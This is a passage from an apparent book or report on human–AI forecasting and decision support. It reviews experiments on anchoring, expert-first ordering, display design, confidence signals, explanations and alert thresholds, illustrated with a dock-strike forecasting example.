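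Dividing the scans between the program and the expert beats using either alone, and the expert reads 300 scans instead of 1,000. It also avoids the mistakes of Agarwal's radiologists, because nobody has to weigh the program's output against the expert's judgement.

The gain depends on the expert being more accurate than the program on the 300 scans the expert reads. This needs a separate test, because scans that are hard for a program may be hard for people too. If the expert were right on only 75% of those 300, dividing the scans would save time but get no more of them right than the program alone. You could not tell this from the expert's overall accuracy of 88.5%.

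Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.22 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations did better against the same benchmark in experiments with some division of labour than in those without (p = 0.031). The two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests.

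A forecasting office can divide its work by subject. In the spare-parts experiment, merchants' overrides made forecasts more accurate only for products in their growth phase. If accuracy were the only aim, the company could have merchants forecast those products and leave the rest to the algorithm. Similarly, an intelligence office might let an AI system forecast routine economic figures and assign its analysts to conditional questions.

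The rule for how much the expert's judgement counts has to be set before anyone sees the individual case. Experts who choose which forecasts to take over are overriding the machine, and most of the bail judges who did this made poor choices.

The organisation also has to check the cases that no expert sees. In the example, the program gets 14 of its 700 scans wrong. If the hospital checks a random 35 of them against later diagnoses, it will find 0.7 errors on average. If the program's accuracy on these scans fell to 90%, it would find about 3.5. With samples of 35, the hospital would notice a decline that serious within a few rounds of checks, but it would need a much larger sample to notice a fall from 98% to 96%.

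## Deciding when the expert sees the machine's forecast

An organisation that wants a forecast from both an expert and a machine has to decide when to show the expert the machine's forecast. An expert who sees it early may anchor on it, shifting their own estimate towards it, but one who sees it late may already have made up their mind.

### Four arrangements

Suppose an analyst at a shipping company has to forecast whether dockworkers at a port will strike before April, and a machine puts the chance at 60%.

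If the machine goes first, the analyst reads the machine's 60% forecast, studies the evidence, and then accepts or changes the figure. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes prison officials in Catalonia who work this way. A program called RisCanvi rates each inmate's risk of reoffending, and officials confirm or modify the rating. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Anchoring may be the reason, but nobody can tell because the officials never record what they would have concluded alone.

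The company could also show the analyst the 60% and the news about the port on the same screen. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes an experiment in which some forecasters saw charts of past data together with a statistical model's predictions. The analyst can study the evidence before looking at the number, but nothing ensures that they will.

The analyst could forecast first, recording an estimate of, say, 30%, then see the machine's forecast of 60% and perhaps revise the estimate. The company could also keep the two forecasts separate, so that the analyst never sees the machine's number and a formula combines the two, for example into a simple average of 45%.

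| Arrangement | Anchoring on the machine | Record of the expert's independent view | Expert's time | Whose forecast it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | Likely | None | One judgement | The machine's, edited by the expert |
| Both at once | Likely | None | One judgement | The expert's, made with the machine's number in view |
| Expert first, then revision | Possible in the revision only | Yes | One judgement and a revision | The expert's |
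| Separate, merged by formula | None | Yes | One judgement | The formula's |

Keeping the forecasts separate prevents the analyst from combining their own information with the machine's. For example, the analyst may know that the employer made a new pay offer this morning, and the machine may have found a union vote that the analyst missed. A formula can average their numbers, but the average doesn't account for what the two facts mean together.

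Experts' wish to own a forecast can also affect its accuracy. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) cites an argument by Önkal and Gönül that forecasters adjust mechanical projections partly to claim the forecast as their own and justify their role. Experts who have already recorded their own forecast may feel less need to adjust the machine's. The order also matters to patients. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a judgement before seeing the AI's output.

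### Physicians who see the AI first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first using conventional sources, then gave the AI their answers, read its response and could revise.

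Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered before seeing it scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering before seeing the AI took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but this difference could also be due to chance.

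The trial is a fair test of how physicians use good advice, but it provides little evidence about protection from bad advice, because the AI was usually right and the researchers inserted no errors. The AI-second group also received a less independent opinion. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but they compared 29 cases from each group and found that it often had not. Its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, but when it had received only the case, it included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in only 3%. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

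When a physician's three diagnoses reappear in the AI's analysis, the physician will probably feel that a second opinion has confirmed them, but the AI may have only repeated them. This may also explain part of the AI-second group's lower score. An easy fix is for the software to send the model only the case and save its analysis before sending it anything the physician has written. Newer models may follow the original instruction better, but this fix prevents copying even when a model doesn't follow it.

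### Radiologists who answer before seeing the AI

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs. For each image, the radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

The radiologists who saw everything at once agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, and those who answered first on 89%. This gap understates the effect, because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about them. The AI put a red flag on any finding it gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Among those who answered first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The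 flag itself therefore seems to have had more influence on the radiologists who saw everything at once.

Anchoring was weak for findings that needed immediate care, where mistakes were most dangerous. When the AI flagged one of these findings, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw everything at once and 90% when they answered first. These figures mean little, because only 7% of the findings were present, and someone who marked nothing on any image would have scored 93%. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, the 4-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

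The radiologists who answered first spent about three minutes on each image, as did the other group. But they found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it lower for speed. A hospital that introduces this order should expect complaints about delay even if there is none.

### Making people commit, wait or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

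When the AI was wrong, participants who had to commit to an answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it followed the AI in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for those who saw its answer immediately. They picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those who saw the answer immediately. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the three methods left much of the harm in place. The methods did not differ significantly, so committing to an answer first may be no better than having time to think, at least for this task.

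Across all the questions, the share of correct ingredients was almost the same with the three methods (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). The methods must therefore have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The reported averages imply about 67% correct in those cases, against 72% with immediate advice. On these figures, making people think first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The exact threshold is uncertain, but if an office's machine is very accurate, delaying its number probably won't by itself make the office's forecasts more accurate.

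Experiments on face matching gave a similar result with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer and did so in about 27% of trials. When the AI was right, they did worse than with automatic advice, but overall they did about equally well.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse when it was wrong. Participants rated the three methods as more complex than immediate advice, but their average wish to use the system was only slightly lower (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and that difference could be chance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95% of physicians in both groups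 said they would use the tool in their daily work. Professionals may therefore accept having to answer first, although these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI. Whether or not they do, a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between the arrangements.

### Whether people defend their first answer

Asking people for a first answer may commit them to it, and so replace over-reliance on the machine with under-reliance. The veterinary radiologists' results are good evidence for this. Those who answered first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, yet the reported accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

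In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same stubbornness across ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

Recent tests with experts have had mixed results on how much this matters. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who received AI advice after a first diagnosis were the most accurate, and were better at telling right advice from wrong than those who received it with the patient's information. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. But in *The Devil's Advocate*, which tested 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians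 on videos of patients with swallowing disorders, answering first helped in cases of medium difficulty and could reduce accuracy in difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, because a senior doctor may see a late contradiction as a challenge to their authority.

In the experiment with trainee teachers, judging first nearly doubled the odds of a right answer when the AI's recommendation was misleading. When the recommendation was right, judging first lowered those odds by 18%. That difference could be due to chance, but a larger loss is hard to rule out because the confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 13% increase. Half of the recommendations in the experiment were misleading. If fewer are misleading at work, even a small loss with right recommendations could matter more there.

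The objection is probably weaker for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers. Someone who moves from 20% to 40% after seeing the machine's forecast has been influenced by it but would still answer "no", so an experiment that records only the answer would count this as no change. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which people made their own forecast first and still moved substantially toward the AI's advice. They gave AI advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65 in their final forecast. Another measure, which counts every participant equally, put the weight of a personal AI's advice at 0.41.

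In an analysis of 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. This is sensible if people are more accurate when they are more confident, and an office can check whether its experts are from its own records.

Asking experts for their own forecast before they see the machine's does not guarantee a more accurate final forecast. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate, but Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and their own earlier experiment found no difference. The better reason to ask for a first estimate is that an office needs it to measure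 how accurate its experts are without the machine.

### Keeping the judgements apart

If experts respond badly to a machine's advice, the organisation can stop showing it to them. Berger and colleagues tested a way of doing this for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with judgements people had already made in the ten datasets. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

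The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which by their averages are about 34 in 100. The AI is right in 21 of those 34, so always following it would give 21 right answers. The second person also picks the right answer in about 21, while a person who receives the AI's advice ends up with it in about 18. On average, then, the second person adds little accuracy to the AI alone, and is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The main advantage over the AI alone is that a person has independently approved every decision, which matters where the law or the public demands it.

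If the forecasts are probabilities, a formula can merge them without a second person, using weights from past scores. Each forecast has to be labeled with its source. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), adding machine forecasts to human ones improved the combined forecast only if the method could identify the individual forecasters.

### A procedure for a probability forecast

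The shipping company could start with the expert-first arrangement and use the results to decide whether to keep it:

1. The office writes a question that the outcome will settle, such as "Will dockworkers at the port stop work for at least 24 hours before 1 April?"
2. The analyst privately records a probability and the main reasons for it. Here it is 30%, because the last two disputes ended in a settlement and the employer has just made a new offer.
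3. The software gives the machine the same question, but not the analyst's estimate or reasons. The machine's forecast is 60%, and the software hides it until the analyst has saved theirs.
4. The analyst compares the two sets of reasons and checks any fact that only one of them used. The machine has found a union vote in favour of a strike, which the analyst had missed. The analyst revises the forecast to 40% and records why. Keeping the first number also requires a reason.
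5. The office saves all three numbers, with their dates and sources, and scores them when the outcome is known. It also scores the plain average of the two independent forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability | Squared error if there is a strike | Squared error if there is no strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first estimate | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Machine | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Analyst's revision | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
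| Average of the first two | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The office should use the analyst's revision until it has scored both the revisions and the plain average on many questions, probably hundreds. If the plain average is more accurate overall, the office should publish it instead, and its analysts can skip the fourth step.

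## Deciding what the screen shows

The shipping company's analyst put the chance of a dock strike at 30% and then saw the machine's forecast of 60%. The screen could instead have shown an instruction to reroute the ships, the label "strike likely", or the 60% followed by a page of reasons. Each version gives the analyst something different to check, and some make a mistake in the forecast much easier to find than others.

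### Proposing a route or helping pilots to plan one

A decision aid can give an expert a finished answer or the means to work one out. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared the two approaches with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to reroute an aircraft in flight because of bad weather. A map showed the current weather and a forecast for one hour later.

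Ten pilots sketched their own routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them an alternative route at the start of each case. All thirty pilots worked through the same four cases.

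In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's automatic suggestion was a poor route that passed to the east, between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was better. The program had searched for a route without turbulence or rain and had treated the weather forecast as certain, although summer storms in Texas can grow and merge unexpectedly. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern one, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer and four of the ten who saw its suggestion automatically.

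Nine of the pilots who saw the suggestion automatically worked out both eastern and western routes in detail, compared with five of the pilots who only sketched and three of those who could ask the computer. Several rejected the western route only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then chose the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might move. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots had already looked at alternatives, so an instruction to do so would not have helped them. They needed to examine the computer's route as critically as their own.

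The first case suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who sketched a route around the north of a storm had to decide at some point whether to turn towards the destination or stay further north. They had to zoom in to decide, which let them see how close the shorter route came to the storm. Six of these ten pilots took a wider path than the computer's, and some talked about what would happen if the storm moved. Eighteen of the other 20 took the computer's route, often after looking at it only on the national map. Both paths were reasonable in this case, but the third case required pilots to ask whether the forecast might be wrong, as some who sketched had done here.

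Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south around a storm and met headwinds, so they used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Nearly all the pilots with computer-generated routes went north, with the wind behind them. In the third case, one pilot who sketched flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

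Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But that is a difference of only three pilots between groups of ten, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The first case is stronger evidence that the screen influenced the pilots' choices, because nine in ten took the computer's route in each group that could see it, compared with two in ten among those who sketched.

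Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997) drew on both experiments in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's work on a problem can change how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

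Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots may then overlook a better route that is not on the screen. Zingale and Woroch (2019), in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, similarly advise designers at the US Federal Aviation Administration to show one suggestion when a tool is very reliable and several when it is less so. This advice comes from an experiment in which novices rerouted simulated air traffic, and experienced controllers might respond differently.

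### Stating a condition or giving an order

In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder published a flight simulator experiment on how pilots respond to icing. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tail, and the right responses to the two can be nearly opposite. Some pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and others had a command display, which showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no display, and those with command displays did worst.

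A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can check this against how the aircraft is handling. An instruction to change the flaps is harder to check, because the pilot must first work out what condition would justify it. Commands save time when they are right, but Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays unless the aid could be perfectly reliable. By the same reasoning, a forecasting office should show the chance of an event separately from any advice about what to do.

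Zhang and colleagues tested whether a tool can support pilots in diverting a flight without giving them an answer. Their "continuous support" marked possible problems throughout the flight at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. Eight pilots had this support, eight received recommendations in an emergency, eight had both and eight had neither.

In one scenario a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the tool recommended Hanover. Hanover looked suitable, but the tool did not account for other aircraft diverting there, which might fill it. All 24 pilots with some form of AI support considered airports they had found themselves. The researchers report that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the tool's limits, and that adding recommendations sped up decisions. With eight pilots in each group, the comparison is as imprecise as the one by Layton and colleagues, but it suggests that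 a recommendation narrows people's thinking less when they already know the situation.

A risk of adjustable tools is that users can change the settings until they get the answer they wanted. A few pilots disagreed with the recommendation and changed the tool's criteria. Those who got it to recommend the airport they preferred took this as confirmation, although their own changes had produced the result. One pilot could not get the preferred result and reconsidered the decision, which was a much better use of the tool. An office that lets analysts change a model's assumptions should therefore keep the original forecast on the screen beside the new one.

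### Probabilities, ranges and labels

A probability already expresses the uncertainty about an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a strike. For a quantity, such as the length of a strike in days, a range is more useful than a single number because it shows the uncertainty. The company can use a forecast of "5 to 20 days, with 80% probability" to decide how long a strike to prepare for, and the office can later check whether about 80% of such ranges contained the true figure.

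A range around a probability is harder to interpret. If 60 of 100 similar disputes ended in a strike, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. If the evidence is three of only five disputes, the estimate is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Someone who had to act at once, with no other information, could reasonably treat both as a 60% chance. An analyst with their own information should let it move the second estimate much further than the first. Showing the number of similar cases is clearer than printing "23% to 88%", which a reader could mistake for a forecast that the chance will change.

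Labels such as "likely" or "high confidence" are quick to read but lose information. One analyst may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%. "High confidence" is worse, because it could mean that the event is very probable or that the evidence for a 60% forecast is good. A label also creates a sharp boundary between nearly identical cases, as the red flag at 60% did for the veterinary radiologists.

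A screen can also show how often the machine has been right overall. This helps an expert decide whether to use the machine at all, but it can lead the expert to accept its advice only about as often as it is right. Zingale and Woroch describe a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann with an aid that was right on 80% of trials, although participants did not know the figure. Some accepted its advice about 95% of the time. Others accepted it about 82% of the time, as if they were trying to match its accuracy, and did worse than the first group.

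Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. If a person cannot tell which answers are wrong and accepts 82% of them at random, they will be right in 0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 20%, or about 69% of cases. Accepting 95% gives 77%, and accepting everything gives 80%. People need to know which answers are wrong, and telling them only that the aid is 80% accurate could even encourage them to reject a fifth of its advice at random.

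Zingale and Woroch therefore recommend showing when a tool is more or less reliable. In the experiment with novices, one algorithm worked better for westbound aircraft and another for eastbound. The screen named the algorithm in use, but this helped only participants who had learned what the names meant. A plain sentence such as "less accurate for eastbound flights" would depend less on training.

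### When the stated confidence is wrong

In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues write that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on the model appropriately. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their pooled analysis. The results differ partly because the studies used different displays. Confidence can help people choose when to follow the AI only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. If the screen shows 90% for every answer, people can't use that number to choose which answers to follow, even if 90% of them are correct.

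Overstated confidence can do more harm than no figure at all. In an earlier example, a "yes" from an aid with a stated accuracy of 90% moved an expert from 30% to 79%. If the aid is really right in only 70% of such cases, the correct figure is 50%:

P(yes) = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

The expert reasoned correctly, but the resulting estimate is still 29 percentage points too high. This one case would not have revealed the problem, so the office has to check past forecasts. If a machine gave a 90% chance to each of 50 events and only 35 happened, the true rate for such events is probably between about 56% and 81%. The office should then show 70% instead of 90%, or at least show the machine's record beside the forecast.

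Air traffic managers in the United States use a weather system that calculates how accurate its forecasts for 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead have recently been. Some managers told researchers that they use these scores to decide how much to trust the current forecast. This works well for weather because each forecast can be checked within two hours. A machine that forecasts strikes or elections may take years to build a comparable record.

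### Traffic lights for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an on-screen warning about doubtful advice. As in the team's earlier randomised trial, physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. This time the model was ChatGPT-5.1, and all 72 physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

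About half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models produced confidence ratings for each recommendation, and the software averaged them. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

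Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, seeded errors lowered the average score across all six cases by 14.0 points, so the signals may have prevented about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

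The lights probably helped more than the reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy. Three of the six recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the accuracy was 50%, and a score from standard medical tests would almost certainly have been higher. If so, the reminder overstated the AI's accuracy in the trial. But every physician in the group saw both signals, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

The main doubt is whether the lights would work as well on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations deliberately, so the three models that rated the recommendations had a good chance of detecting them. Similar models may miss more of the mistakes that a model makes naturally. The language models that Spiro tested tended to make similar forecasting errors, and one of the three raters in the trial was GPT-5.1, which had also written the recommendations. If all three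 share a mistaken belief, the light could be green on a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who has learned to trust the colours may then check less than one without a light.

A hospital can test this before adopting such a system by counting how many of the AI's mistakes in old cases get a red light. It should also count red lights on correct recommendations, since physicians who see too many of these will stop paying attention to red lights. Orange covers a wide range of ratings. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, recommendations rated at 81% and 99% would both be orange, so the percentage beside the light is more informative than its colour.

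### Explanations that fail to expose errors

An explanation might protect experts against wrong advice by letting them see where the machine went wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with acute breathing problems had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when coloured areas on the chest X-ray showed which parts had influenced the model.

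The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The coloured areas often covered parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have made clinicians suspicious but apparently wasn't enough to alert most of them.

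A coloured area shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not what it inferred from it. A clinician who sees colour over the lungs still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. Colour over an irrelevant area is more informative, but only to someone who knows that a model can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Explanations may also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues reported this effect in 2021 among people who judged the tone of written reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Showing the AI's confidence improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

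In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased against one ethnic group and which facts about the person contributed to the bias.

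Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). The researchers made exactly half the recommendations correct and balanced them across every type of profile, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. The recommendations seem to have had a modest influence, and the chart did not clearly reduce it. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average usability score fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100 with the chart.

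The chart was unlikely to help participants identify which recommendations were wrong. It described the AI's bias in general, and a biased system can still be right about a particular person. The researchers had also generated the figures at random, so the chart contained no real information about the advice. The experiment therefore tested whether a warning about bias makes people more cautious, and it provides little evidence about charts based on a real model.

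Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 when they also had the chart. But the gap counts as positive whichever group a participant judged more accurately, so chance alone can produce one, and it tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported fall could therefore occur without any change in fairness. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but a fair comparison would need the same number in each condition.

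### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation is most useful when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out alone. In a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that let people quickly check an AI's route through a difficult maze reduced over-reliance. They made little difference in easy mazes, because people could already check the route themselves. Zhang and colleagues question how often such conditions occur in real work. A diagnosis or forecast rarely comes with a proof that an expert can verify quickly.

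Parts of a forecast can still be easy to verify. Suppose that 5 of a machine's 100 forecasts depend on a false statement, such as a union vote that never took place. An analyst who spends 10 minutes researching each forecast from scratch needs 1,000 minutes to find the five errors, or 200 minutes per error. If each forecast lists its main facts with links to the sources, and checking them takes one minute, the time per error falls to 20 minutes. Many offices would spend that long to find a mistake, though few would spend more than three hours.

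This only catches mistakes in the facts that the machine lists. The analyst can follow every link and still miss an event that the machine left out, as the mammogram readers missed unmarked cancers. It also doesn't catch faulty reasoning from true facts, which a fluent explanation from a language model can easily hide. A screen can make omissions easier to catch by stating what the machine did not examine. If it reads "no information after 5 March", the analyst knows to check for later events.

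Long explanations take time to read and can crowd out more important information. Zingale and Woroch recommend showing the factors behind a tool's suggestion when the user asks for them. Their example is a rerouting tool that considers weather and arrival times. If a controller knows this and has just heard that a runway at the destination has closed, they can see at once that the suggested route may no longer make sense.

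### A screen for one forecast

The shipping company could show its analyst the 60% forecast in either of these ways:

| | Less useful | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast or advice | "Reroute the ships" | "60% chance that dockworkers stop work for at least 24 hours before 1 April" |
| Uncertainty | "High confidence" | "Of 80 earlier events given a 55% to 65% chance, 46 happened (58%)" |
| Reasons | "Labour relations at the port are tense" | "The union voted for a strike on 2 March (link to the result). No information on pay talks after 5 March" |

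An instruction to reroute would combine the forecast with the company's costs. If rerouting costs €150,000 and being caught in a strike would cost €300,000, rerouting is worthwhile when the chance of a strike is above 50%. At 60%, the expected loss from waiting is €180,000, so the company should reroute. At the analyst's revised figure of 40%, the expected loss is €120,000, so the ships should keep to their route. An analyst who sees only "reroute" cannot tell that a moderate change in the forecast would reverse the advice. The screen can show the 50% threshold next to the forecast, as long as the two remain separate.

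The machine's 60% probably needs no correction, since 58% of similar events in its earlier forecasts happened. If only 30 of those 80 events had happened, the screen should show the corrected figure of about 38% and keep the original in the record. When the machine is new and has no record, the screen should show a notice of this, because users might take a blank space as approval.

The reasons let the analyst confirm the union vote in a minute. They also show that the machine forecast omits the employer's latest pay offer, which came after 5 March. The analyst therefore has a specific reason to go below 60%, and can record it. Without the note about missing information, the analyst might have left the forecast unchanged, assuming it already included the offer.

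## Deciding when the machine should give a warning

The shipping company's analyst has so far studied one port at a time. The company could also have a machine monitor all its ports and alert the analyst only when a strike looks likely. Hospitals use similar systems to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations and infections. The machine calculates a score for each case and gives a warning when the score passes a threshold.

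A warning is a hit if the event follows and a false alarm if it doesn't. An event without a warning is a miss. Suppose the machine checks 100 ports every week for 100 weeks, and a strike follows 1 check in 100. The machine gives a warning at 90% of the checks that precede a strike and at 5% of the rest. That makes 90 hits among the 100 checks before a strike and 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15%, are hits.

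Of the machine's warnings, 85% are false, but a manager who hears that its false-alarm rate is 5% may think that only 5% of them are. For half of the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The company can change the threshold without changing the machine. If the scores before strikes and the other scores both follow bell curves of the same width, these are its options:

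| Threshold | Strikes detected, of 100 | False alarms | Warnings per week | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 21 | 5% |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 6 | 15% |
| High | 73 | 99 | 2 | 42% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one detects 17 more strikes but adds 396 false alarms, or about 23 for each extra strike. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 186 for each extra strike. If checking a warning takes an hour and costs €100, checking 186 false alarms costs about €18,600, far less than the €150,000 the company saves by rerouting its ships before a strike. By this calculation, the low threshold is best.

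But this assumes that the analyst checks the 21st warning of the week as carefully as the first. An analyst who opened only 60% of the warnings at the low threshold would catch about 59 strikes, fewer than one who checked every warning at the high threshold.

### Responses to alarms and to silence

People respond to a warning system in two ways. They act when the alarm sounds, which the researcher Meyer called compliance, and they relax when it is silent, which Meyer called reliance, using the word more narrowly than usual. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. A single measure of trust would mix up the two, but an experimenter can measure compliance by how quickly people react to a true alarm, and reliance by how long they take to notice an event the alarm missed.

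People who relax while an alarm is silent can attend to other work, which is much of the reason for having an alarm. They also make omission errors, missing problems that the alarm fails to signal, as the students in Skitka's flight task did.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments on both responses, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, while also watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three nautical miles. An alert, either a voice or a coloured border, helped them find these conflicts.

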